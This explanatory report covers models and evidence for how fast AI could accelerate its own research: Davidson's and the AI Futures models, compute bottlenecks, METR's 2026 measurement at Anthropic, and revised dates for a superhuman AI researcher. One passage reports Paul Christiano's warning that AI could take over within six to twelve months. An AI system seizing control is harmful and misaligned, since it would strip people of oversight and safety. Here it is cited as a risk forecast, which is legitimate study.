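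Other estimates of *r* that Tadepalli collected range from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models, with two for computer vision at about 1.2. Chan and colleagues explain why such figures could be too high or too low. Computing power grew rapidly over the same years, so researchers may have credited software with gains that came from hardware, which would make *r* too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after pretraining, which would make it too low. Some count research labour by the number of people publishing papers in a field, which is a poor guide to research inside companies.

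### Davidson's compute-centric model

*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023) added this feedback loop to the biological anchors model. In this version, AI takes over part of the research before anyone can train AGI, and investors spend more as they see what it can do. Epoch AI programmed the model and built a website where anyone can change the inputs (*An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*).

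Takeoff in this model starts when AI could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by their value, and ends when it could do all of them. "Readily" means that a business could profitably switch to AI with less than a year's work. Assuming AGI arrives by 2100, Davidson gave a 25% chance that takeoff would last under a year, 50% for under three years and 80% for under ten. Davidson gave a 10% chance of takeoff in under a year when measuring it from 20% to 100% of AI research instead, because he expected companies to automate research before the rest of the economy.

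Some inputs came from data, including past trends in the price of computing and the efficiency of algorithms, but the two that mattered most were largely judgement. Davidson's central guess was that AGI would take 10³⁶ FLOP to train with 2020 algorithms, and that AI able to do 20% of tasks would take 10,000 times less.

A simplified calculation shows how this gap and the pace of progress combine:

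length of takeoff = log(gap) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute)

Davidson expected effective compute during takeoff to grow more than fivefold a year, and thought it could grow a hundredfold. Crossing a 10,000-fold gap in effective compute takes 5.7 years at the slower rate and two years at the faster one. With a tenfold gap, takeoff would last 17 months at the slower rate and six months at the faster one. One argument for a small gap is that human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzees', which would correspond to about ten times more training compute in a language model. An argument for a large gap is that language models seemed likely to master some benchmarks with about 10,000 times less compute than others, and jobs vary more than benchmarks do.

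Davidson also guessed how much AI itself would speed up research. He thought that by the start of takeoff, AI might have automated 20% to 40% of the cognitive tasks in AI research, making progress 1.3 to 1.8 times faster. In simulations, this effect grew as AI automated more of the research, and it made takeoff about 2.5 times shorter.

In a comment on Davidson's post, Kokotajlo reduced the model's training requirement from 10³⁶ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP and the gap from 10,000 to 100. He also doubled the returns to software research from 1.25 to 2.5, which he thought fitted the evidence better. With these inputs, progress in the model became explosive in mid-2028. Davidson's own settings gave a date of 2040 for AGI. But according to the AI Futures Project, updating the model with newer data on computing power and algorithms gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

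Whether an earlier AGI date goes with a faster takeoff depends on which assumption changes. If AGI is easier to build than expected, it arrives sooner and the gap is probably smaller, so takeoff is also faster. But if the difficulty of AGI stays the same, a faster takeoff means a later date. In Davidson's simulations, making takeoff two years shorter delayed AGI by three years, because AI that could help with the research arrived later.

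### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 replaces the guess about training requirements with a trend in AI's abilities. Its first stage uses METR's time horizons to predict when the Automated Coder (AC) will arrive. The next stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), and its length depends on how quickly AI improves at research taste. After that, AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence, passing Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) and superintelligence on the way. The project defines superintelligence as AI that is twice as far above the best human experts as those experts are above the median professional.

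The table compares the two models. Davidson's result is a personal forecast based on his model, while the other comes directly from the second model, run with Eli Lifland's settings.

| | Davidson's model | AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff runs from | AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do them all | AC to superintelligence |
| Inputs with data behind them | Price of computing, past algorithmic progress | Time horizons, past growth in computing power, how fast AI has moved through the human range on various tests |
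| Inputs that rely mainly on judgement | Compute needed for AGI, gap between 20% and 100% of tasks | Time horizon needed for an AC, future growth in staff and computing power, how AI's taste will improve |
| Takeoff in under one year | 25% | 26% |
| Takeoff in under three years | 50% | 43% |

The similar probabilities are partly a coincidence, because the two takeoffs start and end at different points.

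The AI Futures Project chose research taste as the main driver of takeoff because it expects experiments to become the scarce resource. When AI writes all the code, a company can prepare far more experiments than its chips can run, so it gains most from choosing better ones. The project asks whether improvements in taste alone would make each doubling of AI's research speed-up quicker than the last. The ratio of one doubling's length to the previous one's is

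b = 2^(1/r − 1)

This differs slightly from the earlier formula because it tracks doublings of the research speed-up rather than of software quality. AI 2027's takeoff model used *r* values of 2.77 and 1.56 at different points, so each doubling took 64–78% as long as the one before. The newer model's median settings imply an *r* of about 0.79, so each doubling takes about 20% longer than the one before. Doublings got shorter in 38% of its simulations. Takeoff can still be fast in the other simulations because the company keeps adding computing power and AI keeps getting better at coding.

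The new model also puts full coding automation three to five years later than its predecessor did. With Lifland's median settings, the old model gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder and the new one gave December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes about two years of the five-year difference to smaller speed-ups from AI before coding is fully automated. It attributes about one year each to updated estimates (mainly about time horizons), slower projected growth in staff and computing power, and the need for computing power to run experiments.

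The two-year change came partly from correcting a mistake about diminishing returns. The old model assumed that if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast forever. In the growth equation, a one-off increase in *L* raises the growth rate at first, but the rate falls back as *A* rises and ideas get harder to find. The old model also assumed that AI would already be giving large speed-ups halfway to full automation, and a bug accounted for about half of that error. These corrections changed the forecast more than any new data did.

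Two forecasters who agree on the time-horizon trend, the threshold and *r* can still predict dates years apart if they disagree about how much AI is already speeding up research. In December 2025, the evidence on this was mostly staff surveys and a few experiments. METR's November 2026 measurements showed more acceleration than the model had predicted.

METR has criticised the complexity of the model, which has 33 parameters. One of them, which controls how much easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last, can by itself move the predicted date of the AC from 2028 to 2049. METR's own model has eight parameters and leaves out time horizons.

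### Anchoring the forecast on uplift and revenue

The August 2026 update reduced this dependence on time horizons because forecasters disagreed so much about the AC threshold and the shape of the trend. Lifland and colleagues kept time horizons as one anchor and added two others, coding uplift and revenue, and each forecaster weighted the three.

Coding uplift got the most weight because its threshold is easier to estimate. An automated coder (AC) should make engineers roughly 20 to 30 times more productive, while guesses about the required time horizon vary far more. The weakness of using uplift is that its current level is uncertain. Kokotajlo's simple calculation from uplift gave a date of May 2028.

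For the revenue anchor, the forecasters related the largest AI company's annual revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. Expecting a slowdown, they assumed that revenue was now growing five- to sevenfold a year, and guessed how much a company would earn when it first had an AC. At sixfold growth, tripling that revenue estimate delays the predicted AC by about seven months. Revenue is a reliable figure, but it depends on prices and on how much computing power a company uses for customers rather than research, as well as on capability. In December 2025, the project had instead extended the revenue trend until it reached $100 trillion a year, close to the size of the world economy, which gave a date around the end of 2031.

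All three anchors gave similar dates for the AC. Kokotajlo's weighted result was about December 2027, and he moved his final median one month earlier because events were following AI 2027 so closely. The agreement between the anchors made him a little more confident. It is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because the same person chose the thresholds for all three and already had a date in mind. The forecasters acknowledge that this may have biased them, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing their estimates.

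The anchors mainly affect when takeoff starts. Another change in August made very fast takeoffs less likely by including the time a company needs to train an AI system with better algorithms. In the earlier model, the company benefited from those algorithms immediately.

### What researchers say about an intelligence explosion

The models calculate the date and the takeoff together, while survey respondents answer separate questions about them. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked respondents to judge an argument that if AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave it a 41–60% chance of being broadly right. Respondents also answered two questions about the years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

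| Median probability | Within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| Technological progress becomes dramatically faster | 20% | 80% |
| AI is vastly better than humans at all professions | 10% | 60% |

The median researcher expects a much slower takeoff than the modellers do. Davidson thought going from AGI to superintelligence would probably take less than a year, while the median researcher gave only a 10% chance of a similar step within two years. The milestones aren't identical, but the researchers' starting point, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), is at least as demanding as Davidson's AGI, so the definitions don't explain the difference.

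The survey doesn't require a respondent's date for HLMI to be consistent with their view of takeoff. About 300 people answered each question on an intelligence explosion, far fewer than gave a date for HLMI, so the published medians don't describe one group's consistent view. Respondents also answer the explosion questions on the assumption that HLMI already exists, so they can ignore how it was developed. In the models, the feedback loop starts before HLMI exists and helps determine when it arrives.

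The answers about particular tasks raise the same problem. Respondents expected AI to be able to research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper by about 2042, five years before they expected HLMI. AI with that ability could speed up AI research considerably. Respondents who believed in the feedback loop should have allowed for this when choosing a date for HLMI, but the survey doesn't show whether any of them did.

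Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the predicted date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, but the median answers to all the explosion questions stayed the same. Most of those medians had not changed since 2016. Under the growth equation, respondents who only thought that AI was progressing faster would expect a shorter takeoff as well as an earlier date. The surveyed researchers may have had other reasons for changing the date, or they may have answered the takeoff questions with round numbers that are slow to change.

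### Compute and experiments as a limit

The growth equation leaves out the computing power researchers need to test their ideas. A company can't copy chips the way it copies software. If experiments are the bottleneck, millions of AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for results.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, replaced labour in the equation with a mixture of labour *L* and research compute *K*. With equal weights, the mixture is

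F = (½ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where *σ* measures how easily one input can replace the other. Suppose *K* stays at 1 while AI increases *L* from 1 to a million. If *σ* is 2, research effort grows about 250,000-fold. If *σ* is 0.5, it only doubles, and no further amount of labour would take it above that. When *σ* is below 1, then, an explosion with fixed computing power requires ideas to get easier to find over time. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, since human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI.

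Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ*, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies responded by using far more of it per employee. This gave a *σ* of 2.58, so compute and labour looked like good substitutes. But larger models may also require larger experiments. When Whitfill and Wu used the number of experiments near the size of the best models instead of total compute, *σ* was −0.10, effectively zero, which would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

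The data don't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of large experiments never changed, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong.

The main reply to the objection is that AI could learn more from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-size result, a company can run a thousand tests with the computing power of one full-size test. That gain comes only once, however, so AI would have to keep getting better at predicting large results from small tests to sustain the feedback loop. Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly improve these predictions, though some innovations show their value only in large runs. Lifland expects companies with abundant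 AI labour to shift towards research that needs less computing power. Better research taste would also help, because it increases what a company learns from each experiment, which is why the AI Futures Model gives it a central role.

Experiments and training runs take time even when there are enough chips. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the usual equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI has to improve in separate rounds. If each round takes at least some minimum time, progress can't become infinitely fast by any date, however large the improvement from each round. It can still be faster than exponential if each round brings a bigger improvement than the last.

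The largest training runs can take three months or more. In the example with a first doubling of 12 months, the eighth doubling would be the first to take less than three months, and it would begin after about four years. From then on, each new model would have to be more than twice as good as the last for progress to stay on the curve. With a first doubling of six months, progress would reach this point at the fifth doubling, after about a year and a half. Companies could delay this point by training models more efficiently or by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but nobody knows how much either method can achieve.

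## The acceleration measured in 2026 and the dates drawn from it

For most of 2026, takeoff forecasters estimated the current pace of AI research from little more than staff surveys and a few experiments. In August, METR sent staff into Anthropic to measure how fast the company was improving its models and how much of that speed came from AI. Several forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier within two weeks of the result.

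### What METR measured

The work ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. The data included scores for unreleased models, but METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it mostly used to analyse data.

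METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5, 2026. METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence of the acceleration is AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A METR chart in 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, shows the scores of Anthropic's models rising by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year since. METR put the ratio of the two rates at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

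Under other reasonable assumptions, for example about the difficulty of the test questions, METR got ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, it got a lower ratio of 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. It also warned that the newest models are close to the maximum score on more and more of Anthropic's benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

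Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models' scores alone could be explained by a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after it. The scores of internal models rule out that explanation, and they raised the estimated acceleration from the 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card to 1.9.

### The share METR credits to AI

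METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. AI's share had changed over time, since other factors probably helped when progress first sped up in late 2025.

So the most influential measurement of the year includes an expert estimate. The 1.9 comes from fitting lines to test scores, and outsiders can check it much more thoroughly than the 80%, which is the opinion of people who had seen confidential data.

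| METR's finding | How METR reached it | What Anthropic let it publish |
|---|---|---|
| AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | Lines fitted to benchmark scores | The trend in scores, including internal models |
| Overall progress is about twice as fast | Judgement based on AECI and other internal measures | AECI, but not the estimates of algorithmic progress |
| Training compute does not explain it | Internal compute data | The conclusion without the evidence |
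| AI accounts for about 80% of it | Judgement based on interviews and internal data | Some of the evidence |

In the interviews, one researcher said that coding an idea and getting an experiment to run used to take a day or two, and that with AI it was worth trying more ideas to see which worked. Others had AI monitor running experiments or take measurements that would once have been too much trouble, and some handed agents ten ideas at a time. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year.

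Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, but METR could say when its findings depended on what was removed. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including its analysis of bottlenecks, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Publishing everything would let outsiders judge the 80% figure for themselves, but it might not settle whether the figure is right.

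In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. The public summary left this out. METR calculated from the numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

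METR has interests of its own, which it disclosed. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

### From twice the pace to a 1.7-fold acceleration

Forecasters of takeoff need the part of the acceleration that comes from AI, because only that part feeds back into research. The conversion takes one line:

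AI-attributable acceleration = 1 + AI's share × (measured pace − 1)

A pace of 1.9 and a share of 80% give 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 1.72. Lifland and colleagues use 1.7. At the same pace, a share of 50% would give 1.45. The all-developer pace of 1.4 with a share of 80% would give 1.32.

To compare 1.7 with AI 2027, the forecasters roughly reproduced the scenario in their model, where progress reached that speed around April 2027. They based their claim that events are five months ahead of the scenario on this comparison. Their model had given a chance of under 4% to this much acceleration in August. Ryan Greenblatt, another forecaster who follows AI research closely, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

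A 1.7-fold acceleration is a much larger effect than a 1.7-fold labour uplift, which would mean only that researchers get 1.7 times as much done. Cotra explains the difference in two steps. Models improve through better algorithms and through more training compute, and AI researchers directly speed up only the algorithms. Better algorithms in turn require both labour and experiments, so extra labour has diminishing returns when the computing power for experiments doesn't grow with it. If *s* is the share of normal progress that comes from algorithms, *m* is how many times faster algorithms improve, and *U* is the labour uplift, then

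overall pace = (1 − s) + s × m, where m = √U

The square root comes from Cotra's assumption that labour and experiments matter about equally. Cotra's other figures imply that *s* is between a half and two thirds. On those assumptions, an uplift of 1.7 makes algorithms improve 1.3 times as fast and speeds up overall progress by 15–20%. For overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast, algorithms must improve 2.05 to 2.4 times as fast, which takes an uplift of about 4 to 6.

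Even that uplift is only enough at first, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster, and the uplift has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra estimates that sustaining a doubled pace may now require a labour uplift of about ten. An uplift of ten is like every researcher thinking, typing and reading ten times faster, which is worth far more than having ten times as many researchers, because people working in parallel get in each other's way.

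### Dating the Superhuman AI Researcher

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).

| Method | What it extends | SAR date |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's skill at choosing and interpreting experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
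| Uplift per ECI point | How much each extra ECI point adds to research productivity | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model | A feedback loop driven by software alone | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulations that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

The research-taste method estimates how good AI's research judgement is now and extends it in a straight line, at the recent pace, until it matches that of the best human researchers. One of the two resulting dates allows for uncertainty in the settings, and the other doesn't. The method doesn't need METR's 80%, because it assumes that the recent pace continues whatever caused it. From November 2026, the two dates are eight and ten months away. Even at half the pace, which is roughly the historical rate, the wait would be only 16 to 20 months, and a SAR would arrive between March and July 2028.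 The early dates therefore come largely from the estimate that AI's judgement is already close to that of the best people, which is based on far less data than the AECI trend.

The labour-uplift method uses informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat, in which staff reported how much the latest model sped up their work. The reported uplift reached 12 in October 2026. An exponential curve fitted to these reports gives the latest date in the table. Lifland and colleagues think this date may be too late, because an exponential leaves out how better AI helps build still better AI. But they also suspect that staff overestimate their own speed-up, which would make the date too early.

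For the automation method, the forecasters extended a chart that Anthropic published in September. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports that Claude "led" more than 26% of the company's AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February. Todd similarly projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and that research would plausibly be close to full automation by the end of that year. The predicted date therefore shifts by about half a year depending on which of these two levels of automation the forecaster chooses as the endpoint.

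Each ECI point has recently added more to research productivity than the one before. In the next method, the forecasters measure how quickly this gain per point has been growing and extend the growth in a straight line. If the staff polls are accurate, AI was already helping noticeably a year ago, the gain per point has grown fairly gently, and a SAR arrives in December 2027. If AI gave no meaningful help a year ago, the whole speed-up happened within twelve months, so the line is steeper and the forecast moves earlier, to July.

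Davidson's simple model predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if better software alone can sustain an accelerating feedback loop. Anyone who thinks the need to run experiments will slow research has no reason to accept that condition, so this date adds little to the others.

The filtered model produces the earliest date. The forecasters ran the AI Futures Model with its existing range of settings and kept only the simulations in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. In half of those, a SAR arrives by February 2027. These simulations are faster than the research-taste line because they include further automation and because AI's research taste is already high in them. In the median case, it matched that of a median human researcher in September 2026. When the forecasters also required a 1.2-fold acceleration in May, the date moved later, because in most of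 the simulations they had first kept, the acceleration rose faster than from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months.

February 2027 deserves the least confidence of these dates. When something happens that a model gave less than a 4% chance, the model's settings may have been too cautious, or its structure may be wrong. Filtering allows only for the first possibility. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no strong conclusion. The assumption about taste is also hard to square with METR's November tests, in which its staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, since one would expect a median researcher to design some that were.

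The dates agree more closely than independent estimates necessarily would, because most of them use METR's assessment, Anthropic's own data or both, and because one team chose all the thresholds.

### How quickly the acceleration could grow

The two conditions on the filtered model also allow a simpler calculation. Suppose that AI sped up progress 1.2-fold in May 2026 and 1.7-fold in November. The excess over the normal pace then rose from 0.2 to 0.7. That is log₂(3.5), or 1.8, doublings in six months, so the excess doubles every 3.3 months. If it keeps doubling at that rate, the time until progress runs at *X* times the normal pace is

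time left = doubling time × log₂((X − 1) ÷ 0.7)

At ten times the normal pace, a year of normal progress takes a little over five weeks. To reach that pace, the excess over the normal pace has to grow to 9, which takes another 3.7 doublings.

| Doubling time of the excess | Threefold pace | Tenfold pace |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 months | 5 months (April 2027) | 12 months (November 2027) |
| 6 months | 9 months (August 2027) | 22 months (September 2028) |
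| 12 months | 18 months (May 2028) | 44 months (July 2030) |

Both rows for slower growth start from the same 1.7 in November. They differ from the first row only in what they assume about whether the last six months were typical, and two estimates aren't enough to settle that. A small error in the May figure would also change the predicted date considerably. If the true value was 1.1, the tenfold pace is eight months away instead of twelve, and if it was 1.3, the tenfold pace is 18 months away. METR's uncertainty about the current pace is many times larger than 0.1.

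Growth could slow because AI may have automated the easiest research tasks first, or because the company may run out of computing power for experiments. The excess could also keep growing quickly, as coding agents did in 2026. Cotra argues that faster research uses up the easy ideas faster, which implies some slowdown unless AI keeps getting better at research.

### Other forecasters in November

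Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave three days of talks on the subject in November and then an interview to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises his view as very rapid progress very soon, with AI possibly taking over within six to twelve months. Christiano wants companies to pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. His warning is about what could happen and gives no median date, so it can't be placed on the same scale as the other forecasts.

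Earlier in the year, Patel thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, but now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. METR's report was one reason for the change, and the results in mathematics were a major one. AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours without showing that it could ask deep new questions. Patel argues that AI research needs such questions even less than mathematics does, because a company wants a training recipe that works and doesn't need a theory of why. Patel cites as an example a researcher's view that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have been developed two years earlier from existing ideas.

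The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (November 2026). Mowshowitz thinks a SAR in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome, but thinks much of the movement was overdue because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing similar speeds for months.

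Most of these forecasters were reacting to the same report, and they also read one another's work, so these revisions are not separate confirmations of an early date.

The big surveys can't yet show whether a wider group finds this evidence convincing, because their forecasts predate it. AI Impacts collected its latest answers in December 2024, and LEAP's 2050 date comes from a wave that closed in May 2026, six months before METR published.

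### How much of the acceleration is AI's doing

Karthik Tadepalli, whose work on the returns to AI research appeared in the discussion of takeoff, first wrote an explainer that largely supported METR's findings. By late November, Tadepalli had become the most detailed critic of the dates others drew from those findings.

Tadepalli's main objection concerns the computing power that researchers use for experiments. METR ruled out *training* compute as the cause, but not experiment compute. In Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, the argument uses a formula from Greenblatt:

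software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

A fourfold labour uplift by itself makes software progress about 2.1 times faster. But a company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. If it raises experiment compute above its previous trend by the same factor as labour, a labour uplift of only 2.1 produces the same acceleration. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for this extra compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

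The argument is plausible, but it rests on what Anthropic should have done, since Anthropic's figures for experiment compute aren't public. It also depends on how AI's contribution is defined. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was still indirectly responsible for their effect. For a forecast, the physical limit on chips matters more than whether AI gets credit for them. AI can write more code next month at little cost, but a company has to buy or rent more chips, so an acceleration that needs them will be harder to sustain.

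The staff polls are easier to criticise. METR treats them as very loose evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, tests such figures by asking what else they would imply. In Greenblatt's formula, a sevenfold labour uplift is equivalent to multiplying experiment compute by about 11 (7^(0.55 ÷ 0.45)). Anthropic should then prefer losing 91% of that compute to losing its best AI models. By a similar calculation, it should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing the models. Tadepalli doubts that the researchers would agree.

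OpenAI has asked its researchers a question of this kind. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its headcount to keep current models rather than go back to GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025. Tadepalli converts both answers into a labour uplift of about 1.3, which would speed up overall progress by only 10–12%. The comparison leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 contributed, and it concerns a different company. But people probably think harder about what they would give up than about which multiple to pick in a chat poll, and the differences in baseline and company can't alone explain the gap between 1.3 and 12.

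This objection weakens some of the dates more than others. The mid-2028 date and the December version of the uplift-per-ECI method depend entirely on self-reports, while METR's 1.9 is not based on them. Discarding the polls would remove the latest date in the table. It would also remove a reason to believe the 80%, because Cotra found it reassuring that the staff's 12 was close to the uplift of ten that a doubled pace seemed to require.

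### One company and one year

METR studied a single developer, and other developers' results look less dramatic. On the public ECI, the best score rose 24 points in the 15 months from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2. That is about 19 points a year, well short of double the 14 a year that Epoch AI estimated for the trend up to September. Companies hold back their strongest models, so public scores can lag behind those of in-house models.

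Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind, which had fallen behind but whose Gemini 4 models caught up with the best public ones in the autumn. He argues that this should not have happened if better internal models were decisive, since Google's published results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. Tadepalli accepts that Anthropic and OpenAI may still be ahead internally. Patel offers some evidence for the other side from OpenAI, where the tenth of researchers who use AI most went from about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Those figures show how much they rely on AI, but not how much it speeds up their research.

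Naam, whose data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter time horizons on real work than METR's benchmarks do, objects to relying on Anthropic's account while the company withholds the strongest evidence. Naam calls withholding it irresponsible for a company that says AI may soon double its pace of progress. Mowshowitz takes the redactions as a sign that the full case is stronger than the public one, and wants Congress to ask for the complete report. METR did say that the missing evidence was the most informative. But readers who can't see it can't tell how much it would change their own estimates, so they should give the 80% about as much weight as a well-informed expert's opinion.

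AECI also measures a narrow kind of work, mostly tasks with clear goals and checkable answers, and METR says the link to broader abilities is uncertain. Tadepalli argues that this matters most for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. People with long timelines often accept that AI could automate AI research, but expect progress to stall afterwards because training AI for other professions requires data that nobody can collect inside an AI company. METR's report has no evidence on the step from AI research to other professions. Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project expect a SAR to clear such obstacles quickly, but they already expected this before the report because of their view of takeoff.

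The evidence for the acceleration is stronger than the evidence for its cause. Even the lowest of METR's alternative estimates is above 1, and a forecaster who rejects the 80%, the staff polls and the filtered model can still extend the recent pace. The weakness is that the data cover a short period. METR compares one year with the nineteen months before it, and about 70% of AI's estimated contribution (0.5 of the 0.7) appeared in the last six months. Forecasters will not have twice as many months of the faster trend to fit until about October 2027, and by then the earliest dates predicted for SAR will have passed.
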